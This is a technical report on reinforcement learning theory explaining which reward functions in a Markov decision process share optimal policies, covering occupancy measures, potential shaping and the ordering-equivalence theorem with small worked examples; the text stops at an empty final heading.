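# Reward functions with the same optimal policies: the shape of the equivalence classes and why no simple set of transformations describes them

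## Rewards, policies and optimal actions in a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, at each step. The reward function is the rule that determines these numbers. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time, so a designer uses the reward function to specify a task. The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the same MDP, many different reward functions make exactly the same behaviour best. This report is about which reward functions do so, and what the resulting groups look like inside the space of all reward functions.

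Suppose two designers want a robot to drive to a charging point by the shortest route. The first gives a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The second does the same but also subtracts 5 whenever the robot bumps into a wall. Bumping into a wall wastes a step, so a perfect optimiser never does it under either reward, and it drives the same routes under both (assuming it can reach the charger from everywhere). Under the first reward, an imperfect robot that occasionally bumps into a wall may do better than one that takes long detours, but under the second it may do worse. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, a relation this report calls *optimality equivalence*, but they lack *ordering equivalence*, the much stricter relation in which two rewards rank all policies the same way.

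Often only the weaker relation matters in practice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies algorithms that infer a reward function from data such as expert demonstrations. If two rewards induce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. But someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy doesn't need to distinguish them, because any reward with the right optimal policies is enough.

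### The decision process

An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s' with probability τ(s'|s,a), where τ is the transition function. The agent's first state is drawn from a start distribution μ. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount γ is strictly between 0 and 1. In a *fixed MDP*, all of these stay constant and only the reward varies.

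The reward R(s,a,s') may depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it lands in. Averaging over the landing state gives the *expected reward*:

r(s,a) = Σ_s' τ(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s')

An action that gives a reward of 10 if it leads to a particular state, which happens with probability 1/10, and 0 otherwise has expected reward 1, the same as an action that always gives a reward of 1. Skalse (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that replacing R by its expectation r changes neither the expected return of any policy nor the optimal values defined below, but that this holds only for the transition function used to compute r. If the probability in the example rises from 1/10 to 1/5, the first action has expected reward 2, while the second still has expected reward 1.

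A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The expected return J(π) is the average return when the agent follows π from the start distribution.

### Optimal values and gaps

V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft, that a single deterministic policy can achieve V* from every state, even when V* is defined over policies that can use the whole history and randomise. The best plans from different states need not conflict, because the return the agent can still earn after a step depends only on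 the state it has reached. The best continuation from a state is therefore the same however the agent got there.

The same fact gives the *Bellman optimality equation*, one equation for each state:

V*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' τ(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]

In words: the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate expected reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. V* appears on both sides, so this is a system to solve and not a formula to evaluate. It always has exactly one solution. If one puts any guess for V* into the right-hand side, the left-hand side is a new guess whose largest error is at most γ times the old one, and repeating the step drives the error to zero. (Agarwal and colleagues prove this for the version of the equation written with Q*, and the argument for V* is the same.)

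The quantity inside the square brackets is Q*(s,a). The *gap* of an action is how far it falls short of the best one:

δ(s,a) = V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

Gaps are never negative. Much of the literature uses the optimal advantage A* = Q* − V*, which is the gap with its sign reversed. The *optimal action set* O(s) contains the one or more actions whose gap is zero in state s. Skalse defines an optimal policy as one that gives positive probability only to optimal actions in every state, and this report uses that definition. It is slightly stricter than requiring the highest expected return J, because a policy can take a suboptimal action in a state it never visits without lowering J.

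A policy is therefore optimal exactly when, in every state s, it gives positive probability only to actions in O(s). The optimal action sets determine the set of optimal policies, and vice versa. The sizes of the positive gaps do not affect which policies are optimal.

### Two small problems

The first problem has one state and three actions, and every action leads back to the same state. A reward function is therefore three numbers, (r1, r2, r3). Always taking the action with the largest reward is optimal, so V* = max(r1, r2, r3)/(1 − γ). Taking a worse action once lowers the return by the difference in immediate reward, because the agent is back in the same state afterwards. So the gap of action i is max(r1, r2, r3) − ri for any discount γ. The reward functions (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) both make action 1 the only optimal action, but the worst action is action 3 under the first and action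 2 under the second.

The second problem has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions in each. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state, both with certainty. The discount factor is 0.5, and each run starts in either state with probability 1/2. One possible reward function gives 3 for switching from state 1, −1 for switching from state 2, and 0 for staying. An agent that looked only one step ahead would switch out of state 1 and then stay in state 2 forever to avoid the reward of −1. Switching back is better only if the discounted rewards that follow outweigh that −1.

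Suppose that the agent always switches. Its values satisfy

V(1) = 3 + 0.5·V(2) and V(2) = −1 + 0.5·V(1).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(1) = 2.5 + 0.25·V(1), so V(1) = 10/3 and V(2) = 2/3. Staying once and then always switching yields 0.5 × 10/3 = 5/3 from state 1, which is less than 10/3, and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 from state 2, which is less than 2/3. The Bellman equation therefore holds in both states, so V*(1) = 10/3 and V*(2) = 2/3, and "switch" is the only optimal action in each. Staying has a gap of 5/3 in state 1 and 1/3 in state 2.

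Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly converges to the same answer. Starting from a guess of (0, 0) for the two values, it gives (3, 0), then (3, 1/2), then (13/4, 1/2), and so on towards (10/3, 2/3). In the first round, staying looks better in state 2 because the guess doesn't yet include the reward of 3 available in state 1. From the second round on, switching looks better.

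### Expected return as a dot product

J is a nonlinear function of the policy. In the two-state problem, let the agent always switch from state 2, and switch from state 1 with probability p. Its expected return from state 1 is 10p/(2 + p). This is 0 at p = 0 and 10/3 at p = 1, but at p = 1/2 it is 2 rather than the halfway value 5/3, because p affects both what the agent does in state 1 and how often it comes back there. A change of variables makes J linear, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) and many other works use this.

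The new variable is the *occupancy measure* of the policy, the discounted expected number of times that it takes each action in each state:

x_π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

The expected return is the sum over time of γ^t times the expected reward at time t. The expected reward at time t is itself a sum over states and actions, each weighted by its probability at that time. Swapping the order of the two sums collects everything that multiplies a given r(s,a), and what multiplies it is exactly x_π(s,a). Therefore

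J(π) = Σ_{s,a} x_π(s,a) · r(s,a),

which is the dot product of two lists of numbers. The first depends on the policy and the MDP but not on the reward, and the second doesn't depend on the policy. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, go through the same derivation with an extra factor of 1 − γ in the definition, which makes the occupancies add up to 1. Skalse's version keeps a separate count for each landing state, so that the dot product is with R itself.

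For the two-state problem, the four deterministic policies come out as follows.

| Policy | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Occupancy of (stay in 1, switch from 1, stay in 2, switch from 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Stay in 1, switch from 2 | 0 | −1 | (3/2, 0, 0, 1/2) |
| Switch from 1, stay in 2 | 3 | 0 | (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0) |
| Always switch | 10/3 | 2/3 | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

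With its entries in the same order, the reward is (0, 3, 0, −1). Its dot product with the last occupancy is 3 − 1 = 2. This is the average of 10/3 and 2/3, as expected when a run is equally likely to start in either state.

The return that a policy loses, compared with an optimal one, equals the sum of all the gaps, each weighted by the policy's occupancy. This is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford. For example, the policy that always stays has occupancy 1 on each of the two staying actions, whose gaps are 5/3 and 1/3, so its return is 2 less than that of always switching.

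### Rewards as points in a space

In a fixed MDP, then, a reward is a list of numbers with one entry per state and action, which is how *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets it up. Two such lists can be added entry by entry, and a list can be multiplied by a number, so rewards are points in a vector space. That space has three dimensions in the one-state problem and four in the two-state problem. (Keeping the landing state as a separate argument gives a larger space, with eight dimensions in the two-state case.)

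Four words from geometry describe the sets that turn up in this space and in the space of occupancies.

- A set is **convex** if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex and a crescent moon isn't.
- A **polytope** is a bounded convex body with flat sides and finitely many corners, like a cut gemstone.
- A **face** of a polytope is the set of its points that lie furthest in some direction. Put a die on a table, flat or balanced on an edge or a corner: whatever touches the table is a face in this sense, so corners and edges count too. By convention so does the whole polytope, the case in which every point ties.
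- A **cone** is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members, like the beam of a lamp standing at the origin. A cone is convex if it also contains all sums of its members. Two separate beams together still make a cone, but not a convex one, since a point from one beam plus a point from the other may land in the dark between them.

The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope. What cuts it out is a bookkeeping rule for each state s:

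Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} τ(s|s',a') x(s',a')

The discounted number of visits to s equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted number of arrivals. Agarwal and colleagues also state the converse, that any list of non-negative numbers satisfying this equation at every state is the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing each x(s,a) by the total for its state gives such a policy. The corners of the polytope come from deterministic policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the version of this fact for problems with a fixed number of steps.

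In the two-state problem, this polytope is two-dimensional, because the bookkeeping rules fix the two staying entries once the two switching entries are known. Plotting the discounted number of switches from state 1 against the discounted number from state 2 gives a kite with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2), one for each deterministic policy. If every run started in state 1 instead, the kite would become a triangle, because the two policies that stay in state 1 would never reach state 2 and would therefore have the same occupancy measure.

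A reward sets the direction in which the return increases across this picture. With x for switches from state 1 and y for switches from state 2, the reward solved above gives a return of 3x − y, which is highest at the kite's corner (1, 1), where the agent always switches. If the penalty for switching from state 2 rises from 1 to 1.5, the return becomes 3x − 1.5y, which equals 1.5 at both (1, 1) and (1/2, 0). The whole edge between those corners is then optimal, and the gap for staying in state 2 drops to zero.

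In the one-state problem, the rewards for which action 1 is the only optimal action form a convex cone in the space of rewards. These are the rewards with r1 > r2 and r1 > r3. Multiplying such a reward by a positive number, or adding two of them, preserves both inequalities.

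## What "the same optimal policies" can mean

The one-state rewards (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have the same optimal policies on any reading of that phrase. When there are ties, or states that the agent never visits, whether two rewards have the same optimal policies can depend on the reading.

Two rewards in a fixed MDP are *optimality equivalent* if they have the same optimal action set in every state:

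O₁(s) = O₂(s) for every state s.

This is the same as having equal sets of optimal policies. If the action sets agree, so do the optimal policies, by the definition of an optimal policy. Conversely, the optimal policies determine O(s), because it is the set of actions that at least one of them takes with positive probability in s. Optimal policies never take suboptimal actions, and every optimal action a in s is taken by some optimal policy, such as one that takes a in s and an optimal action in each other state. That policy can be deterministic, so comparing only the deterministic optimal policies is equivalent to comparing all of them.

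For any choice of a non-empty set of actions in each state, some reward makes exactly those actions optimal. One such reward has an expected value of 0 for the chosen actions and −1 for all others. An agent that takes only the chosen actions gets an expected total of 0, the highest possible, so V* is 0 in every state and every other action has a gap of 1. With |A| actions and |S| states there are therefore (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes of optimality-equivalent rewards, the number that Skalse gives. The one-state problem has seven: three with a single best action, three with a two-way tie for best and one in which all actions tie. The two-state problem has nine.

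### One policy that carries all the information

Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy *maximally supportive* if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. They prove that one such policy determines the reward as precisely as the whole set of optimal policies does, which is up to exactly those changes that preserve the set of optimal actions in every state. A maximally supportive policy takes all the optimal actions in a state and no others, so it is enough to reconstruct every other optimal policy.

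In the two-state problem, raising the penalty for switching from state 2 to 1.5 makes staying there optimal too. A policy that always switches from state 1 and tosses a coin in state 2 is then maximally supportive, and anyone who knows that it is can read off the optimal actions in each state. Always switching is also optimal, but it is the only optimal policy when the penalty is 1, so someone who sees only that policy can't tell whether staying in state 2 is optimal as well.

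The coin can have any bias, provided the bias doesn't depend on anything about the reward beyond which actions are optimal. Skalse and colleagues have to assume this, because otherwise one could encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability of staying, and the policy would reveal far more than the optimal action sets.

### Optimal from the start state only

Many authors use the looser definition, under which a policy is optimal if it has the highest expected return J, whatever it would do in states it never visits.

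Suppose every run of the two-state problem starts in state 1. The first reward gives 4 for staying in state 1 and 0 for everything else. The second is the same, except that it also gives 3 for staying in state 2. Under both, the agent does best by staying in state 1 forever, for a return of 8. What it would do in state 2 doesn't affect that return, so the same policies maximise J under both rewards, namely all those that never leave state 1. But the two rewards are not optimality equivalent, because the best action in state 2 differs. Under the first reward, the agent should switch back to state 1, which is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, whereas waiting one step before switching is worth only 2. Under the second, it should stay in state 2, because 3 per step forever is worth 6.

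Rewards that are optimality equivalent have the same J-maximising policies, so the start-state relation is the weaker of the two. The two relations coincide if every state has positive start probability, because every action that a policy takes in a state then has positive occupancy, and any suboptimal action lowers the return. They also coincide if every policy visits every state with positive probability. It is not enough for every state to be reachable. In the example, the agent can choose to go to state 2 at any time, but no J-maximising policy goes there. Skalse assumes that all states are reachable and still has to define optimality state by state.

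The main papers differ on this point, and one of them is not consistent about it:

| Work | What counts as optimal |
| --- | --- |
| Skalse | Taking only optimal actions, in every state |
| Skalse and colleagues | Highest J in the definitions, but optimal actions in every state in the proof about maximally supportive policies |

The claim of Skalse and colleagues about the whole set of optimal policies would be false under the J definition, because the pair of rewards above is a counterexample. Their theorem should therefore be read state by state. They treat unvisited states in a separate result, about the runs from a maximally supportive optimal policy. These runs determine the optimal action sets only in the states that the policy visits. Rewards in other states can vary a lot, but not without limit. In the example, the reward for staying in state 2 can be anything below 8, but above 8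 the agent would leave state 1 to get it.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the start-state notion throughout, with a single fixed start state and only deterministic policies. It examines which tasks a reward function can express, including tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies. A reward realises such a task if all the acceptable policies have the highest return from the start state and every other policy has a lower return. In one example with two states, the agent never reaches the right-hand state. No reward can make "action 2 on the left, action 1 on the right" the only optimal policy, because "action 2 in both" always has the same return. If optimality is instead judged at every state, a reward can single out the first policy by rewarding action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right.

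### Sharing at least one optimal policy

Someone who only wants a good policy might use a weaker definition, under which two rewards are equivalent if at least one policy is optimal for both. Such a policy exists exactly when O₁(s) and O₂(s) overlap in every state.

Sharing at least one optimal policy is not a transitive relation, so it doesn't divide rewards into equivalence classes. In the one-state problem, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) share the policy of always taking action 1, and (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share the policy of always taking action 2, but (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) share no optimal policy. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so it shares an optimal policy with every other reward. If the relation were transitive, all rewards would therefore be in one class.

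It also gives weaker guarantees than it seems to. Suppose the true reward is (1, 0, 0) and an agent optimises (1, 1, 0) instead. The agent may well settle on action 2, which is suboptimal under the true reward. The reverse substitution is safe because an agent that optimises (1, 0, 0) takes action 1, which is also optimal under (1, 1, 0). In general, a substitute is safe if, in every state, all of its optimal actions are also optimal under the true reward. This relation is useful to someone who needs only one optimal policy, but it is not symmetric.

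Skalse and colleagues point out that the same asymmetry limits the harm from wrongly assuming that a policy is maximally supportive. An observer who makes this mistake will judge some optimal actions to be suboptimal, but won't judge any suboptimal action to be optimal.

### Agreeing after tie-breaking

A planning algorithm usually returns one optimal policy rather than all of them. It breaks ties by some rule, such as choosing the lowest-numbered optimal action. One could then call two rewards equivalent if the algorithm returns the same policy for both.

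For any fixed tie-breaking rule, this is an equivalence relation, but the classes depend on the rule. If the rule picks the lowest-numbered optimal action, (1, 1, 0) is in the same class as (1, 0, 0). If it picks the highest-numbered one, (1, 1, 0) is in the same class as (0, 1, 0). Either way, the one-state problem has only three classes instead of seven, and the zero reward, which makes every action optimal, is in the same class as a reward with only one optimal action.

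Skalse proves that a rule that returns more than one action has the same problem unless it always returns all the optimal actions. If a rule assigns to each reward a non-empty set of optimal actions in each state but ever leaves out an optimal action, it gives the same output for two rewards with different optimal policies. This is true even if the rule's choice of actions depends on the reward itself.

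The proof is by descent. Suppose the rule leaves out some optimal actions for the reward R₁. Since every choice of non-empty action sets belongs to some reward, there is a reward R₂ whose optimal actions are exactly those the rule returned for R₁. If the rule returns all of R₂'s optimal actions, its output is the same for both rewards, although R₁ has more optimal actions. Otherwise, take a reward R₃ whose optimal actions are exactly those the rule returned for R₂, and continue. The sets get smaller each time and can't become empty, so the rule must eventually return all the optimal actions of some reward, and its output for that reward is the same as for the one before.

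An example in the one-state problem is the rule "drop the highest-numbered optimal action, unless it is the only one". For (0, 0, 0), the rule returns actions 1 and 2, which are exactly the optimal actions of (1, 1, 0). For (1, 1, 0), it returns action 1, which is the only optimal action of (1, 0, 0). For (1, 0, 0), it also returns action 1. The rule therefore gives the same result for (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), although their optimal actions differ.

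### Which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones

The set of optimal actions in each state can be any non-empty set of actions, whatever the sets in other states are. A set of deterministic policies can therefore be the full set of optimal ones exactly when it can be formed by listing at least one permitted action for each state and allowing every combination. In the two-state problem, nine of the 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies have this form.

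"Take the same action in both states" is one of the six that don't. It contains two policies, always stay and always switch. If both are optimal, then staying and switching are both optimal in each state, so the two policies that stay in one state and switch in the other are also optimal. In the kite of occupancy measures, always stay and always switch are at opposite corners, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the only face that contains both is the whole kite.

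Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the task of taking a different action in each of two states. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns either task into the other. Another of their examples is "always move in the same direction" in a grid, which four policies satisfy, one for each direction. A reward that makes all four optimal must make every direction optimal in every cell, so in a grid of nine cells all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies are optimal.

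Abel and colleagues judge policies from the start state, so their results don't necessarily carry over to optimality in every state. Their result for the two-state task does, as they note, and it holds for any transition function or discount. In general, though, the two conventions allow different sets of optimal policies. Suppose the stay-or-switch problem starts in state 1, and the reward is −1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else. Every deterministic policy then has the highest possible return except the one that switches from state 1 and stays in state 2. No reward makes exactly those three policies optimal in every state, because such a set must include every combination of the actions that are optimal in each state, and here that would include the fourth policy.

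Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. Some tasks that fail the stricter requirement meet this one. Suppose again that runs start in either state with equal probability, and take the task "anything except always switching". A reward of −1 for each switch gives always switching a return of −2, each of the two mixed policies −1/2, and always staying 0, so all three acceptable policies have higher returns than the fourth.

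It doesn't help with "take the same action in both states". From any deterministic policy, one can reach an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time without the return ever falling. A route between always staying and always switching passes through a mixed policy, which stays in one state and switches in the other, so some mixed policy is at least as good as the worse of the two. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a related impossibility for an environment with a random start state, where each policy spends half its time on each of its two chosen state-action pairs. Together, the two policies that repeat an action use the same four pairs as the two that don't, and use them equally often. The two groups therefore have the same average return, so the policies in one group can't both be strictly better than those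 in the other.

For optimality in every state, a quick test shows whether a set of deterministic policies can be the full set of optimal ones. We count the different actions that its members take in each state and multiply these counts. The set passes if the product equals the number of policies in it. For always stay and always switch, the product is 2 × 2 = 4, but the set has only two members, so it fails. Testing optimality from a fixed start state takes more work. Abel and colleagues compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of all policies that differ from one of them in a single state. They then use linear programming to find a reward, if one exists, that gives the acceptable policies equal value and the others lower value.

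They ran this procedure on random sets of about one to five acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets were impossible for any reward to express, and the share that a reward could express was smaller when the policies in a set differed more from one another. An environment with four states and three actions has 81 deterministic policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets can be exactly the policies that are optimal in every state.

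## The three transformations that preserve the ranking of all policies

Two rewards are ordering equivalent if they rank all policies, including randomised ones, the same way. Ordering equivalence is much simpler to describe than optimality equivalence. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve the ranking, and any two rewards with the same ranking differ by a combination of them.

### Scaling, redistribution and shaping

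*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, doubling the stay-or-switch reward turns (0, 3, 0, −1) into (0, 6, 0, −2), where the entries are the rewards for staying in state 1, switching from state 1, staying in state 2, and switching from state 2. Every policy's expected return doubles, so the ranking stays the same. The number must be positive because zero would make all policies tie and a negative number would reverse the ranking.

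*S'-redistribution* is any change to R(s,a,s') that leaves every expected reward r(s,a) as it was. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 1/4 and to another with probability 3/4. Adding 3 to the reward for landing in the first and subtracting 1 from the reward for landing in the second changes the expected reward by 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. The return of a single run may change, but no policy's average does. Redistribution can also put any number at all on an impossible transition. In the stay-or-switch problem it can do nothing else, because every action has a certain result: R(1, stay, 2) could be a million without any effect. (Anyone who writes rewards as r(s,a) from the start can forget about redistribution, and the proof below does so until its last line.)

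*Potential shaping* starts from a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every transition from s to s'. It comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, who proved that it keeps the optimal policies and that, without further assumptions about the MDP, no other added term is sure to. Here is what it does to the stay-or-switch reward when Φ(1) = 2, Φ(2) = 0 and γ = 0.5:

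| Action | Old reward | Added term | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Switch from 1 | 3 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Switch from 2 | −1 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

The new reward has no penalty for switching from state 2 and adds one for staying in state 1, so it looks like a different task. But the expected return of each of the four deterministic policies has fallen by exactly 1, from 0, −1/2, 3/2 and 2 to −1, −3/2, 1/2 and 1.

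Adding the same constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In the one-state problem, shaping can only add a constant, so it can turn (3, 1, 0) into (4, 2, 1) or (2, 0, −1), for example.

### Why shaping shifts every return by the same amount

Take any run through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

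The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps only γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The potential takes finitely many values and γ is below 1, so γ^T·Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of the run by −Φ(s₀), and the agent's policy does not affect s₀. Averaged over the start distribution, the change is −Σ_s μ(s)Φ(s) for every policy. In the example that is −(2 + 0)/2 = −1.

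Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, make precise the analogy with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on where the path starts and ends, not on the route. An infinite run has no end, so its total shaping reward depends only on its starting state. They also prove the converse, that a reward is a pure shaping term if it gives the same total on all infinite runs from the same starting state.

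An agent can earn shaping reward by going round in a loop, but the discounted total is no higher than it would get by doing anything else. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the result is sometimes explained too strongly, by saying that loops earn no shaping reward at all. For example, let Φ(1) be −2 and Φ(2) be 0. An agent that stays in state 1 forever earns a shaping reward of 0.5 × (−2) + 2 = 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. An agent that switches to state 2 and stays there gets the same total, because it earns 2 immediately and 0 at every later step.

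The cancellation relies on runs never ending. If a run stopped after T steps, the term γ^T·Φ(s_T) would remain, and the agent could influence it. Jenner and colleagues deal with this by modelling the end of a run as a state that the agent never leaves.

### The theorem and its proof

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that there is nothing to add to the list. Two rewards in a fixed MDP are ordering equivalent if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. Written out, this means that

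R₂(s,a,s') = c·R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + Z(s,a,s')

for some positive number c, some potential Φ and some Z whose expected value is zero for every state and action. The order in which one applies the three changes doesn't matter. Shaping with Φ and then doubling, for example, has the same effect as doubling and then shaping with 2Φ. (Skalse gives the result again as Theorem 26.)

The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every state. Otherwise, any change to the reward in an unreachable state would leave every return the same.

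Scaling multiplies every expected return by c, shaping adds the same constant to all of them, and redistribution leaves them unchanged, so all three preserve the ranking of policies. To prove the converse, suppose that two rewards rank all policies the same way. We must then find c and Φ, which we do using the polytope of occupancy measures.

Expected return is linear on this polytope, since J(π) is the dot product of the occupancy measure with r. An occupancy measure has |S||A| entries, which must satisfy one bookkeeping rule per state. None of these |S| rules is redundant, so the polytope lies in a flat space with |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. The polytope has the same dimension as that space. To see why, take a policy that gives every action positive probability. It visits every state, so all its occupancies are positive. They stay positive after a small enough step in any direction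 that respects the bookkeeping rules, so the step ends at the occupancy measure of another policy. In the stay-or-switch problem, |S|(|A|−1) is 2 × 1 = 2, and the polytope is the flat kite.

Next, consider small steps from this fully randomised policy, and suppose that r₁ doesn't make all policies tie. If a step leaves the return under r₁ unchanged, the two policies tie under r₁, so they must also tie under r₂, and the step leaves that return unchanged too. The two linear functions therefore have the same level lines, or level planes in higher dimensions, and can differ only in how steeply they rise and in which direction across those lines. So there is a number c such that any step along the polytope changes the return under r₂ by c times as much as under r₁. This c must be positive, because otherwise some strict comparison would be reversed or become a tie. If r₁ does make all policies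 tie, then so does r₂, and we can take c = 1.

The difference r₂ − c·r₁ then gives every policy the same expected return. A reward with this property is *trivial*, and it remains to show that every trivial reward is a shaping term. The bookkeeping rules themselves supply the link. Move everything except μ(s) to the left-hand side of the rule for state s, multiply the rule by −Φ(s), and add up the results for all states:

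Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) · [γ Σ_s' τ(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s)] = −Σ_s μ(s)Φ(s)

The square bracket is the expected shaping term, and the right-hand side is the shift from the telescoping sum. Shaping a reward therefore means adding multiples of the bookkeeping rules to it. By a standard result in linear algebra, a linear function that is constant on all solutions of a system of linear equations is a linear combination of those equations. A trivial reward is constant on the polytope, which has full dimension in the flat space defined by the rules, so the reward is constant on that whole space too. It is therefore a shaping term for some Φ. This gives r₂ = c·r₁ plus shaping, and when we go back from r to R, any remaining difference is redistribution.

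A reward function can be trivial even if its values differ. The added terms in the table, (−1, −2, 0, 1), form a trivial reward function because every policy in the stay-or-switch problem has an expected return of −1 under it.

Skalse reaches the last step differently, by counting dimensions in the larger space of rewards R(s,a,s'). Redistribution accounts for |S||A|(|S|−1) of them and shaping for |S|, which leaves |S|(|A|−1), the dimension of the polytope. In the stay-or-switch problem, the 8 dimensions split into 4 for redistribution, 2 for shaping and 2 that remain.

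*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states the theorem geometrically: two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when the angle between them is zero after projection. This is right for non-trivial rewards if the projection is onto the directions parallel to the polytope. The paper's definition instead projects onto the span of the occupancy measures, which has one dimension too many. In the one-state problem that span is the whole space, so the projection would change nothing and would leave (3, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 1) at a positive angle, although they rank all policies alike.

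The proof uses only comparisons between policies close to a single fully randomised one. So if two rewards rank the policies in some small neighbourhood of that policy the same way, they rank all policies the same way. Unless a reward is trivial, its optimal policies lie on the boundary of the polytope, and another reward can have the same optimal policies but rank the remaining policies differently.

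### What the classes look like

In the stay-or-switch problem, one can always use shaping to bring both staying rewards to zero. The potential that does it is the value of staying in the state forever, which is twice the reward for staying there once. The result is a reward of the form (0, u, 0, v), where

u = switch₁ + stay₂ − 2·stay₁ and v = switch₂ + stay₁ − 2·stay₂.

The four numbers on the right-hand sides are the original rewards. For the shaped reward in the table, (−1, 1, 0, 0), the formulas give u = 3 and v = −1, which recovers the reward it came from.

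Every reward now corresponds to a point (u, v) in a plane, and two rewards correspond to the same point exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. The remaining transformation, scaling, moves a point along the ray from the origin through it. The trivial rewards are all at the origin, and every other class is a single ray without its endpoint. For example, the reward (1, 9, −1, −5) gives (6, −2), which is twice (3, −1), so it ranks all policies exactly as (0, 3, 0, −1) does. The reward (0, 3, 0, 0) gives (3, 0), which is on a different ray. It also makes always switching the only optimal policy, but it ranks always staying equal to staying in 1 and switching from 2, while (0, 3, 0, −1) ranks always staying higher.

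The same picture holds in any fixed MDP. Once one factors out shaping and redistribution, |S|(|A|−1) dimensions remain, with the trivial rewards at the origin and each non-trivial class a single open ray. Skalse shows that one can do the factoring out with any fixed policy in place of "always stay", by using its value function as the potential and then averaging over the landing state. (The metrics in *STARC* (2023), which measure how far apart two rewards are, start with a step of this kind.)

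In the space of rewards itself, the trivial rewards of the one-state problem form the line of points (k, k, k). Every other class is a half-plane that starts at this line, like a page attached to the spine of a book. There is one half-plane for each direction away from the line, so there are infinitely many classes, whereas optimality equivalence has only seven. Skalse proves that, leaving aside the case of a single action, the two relations coincide only if there is one state and two actions. If we ignore constant shifts, the rewards then have one dimension, which both relations divide into two rays, where one action or the other is better, and the origin, where the actions tie.

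Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies whatever potential is used. As a result, any set of candidate rewards that leaves some room around one of its members contains infinitely many rewards with the same ranking as that member. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by adding small multiples of one shaping term to the member. Narrowing the set therefore can't identify a single reward while any such room remains.

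None of the three transformations involves the start distribution. So if two rewards rank all policies alike for one start distribution from which the agent can reach all states, they do so for every other such distribution. By contrast, two rewards can have the same J-maximising policies when runs start in state 1 and different ones when they start in state 2. Ordering equivalence also implies optimality equivalence in every state, including states that an optimal policy never visits. Shaping lowers V*(s) and Q*(s,a) by the same Φ(s), which leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and scaling multiplies the gaps by c. Optimal actions, which have a gap of zero, therefore stay optimal.

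### Why this is a clean description

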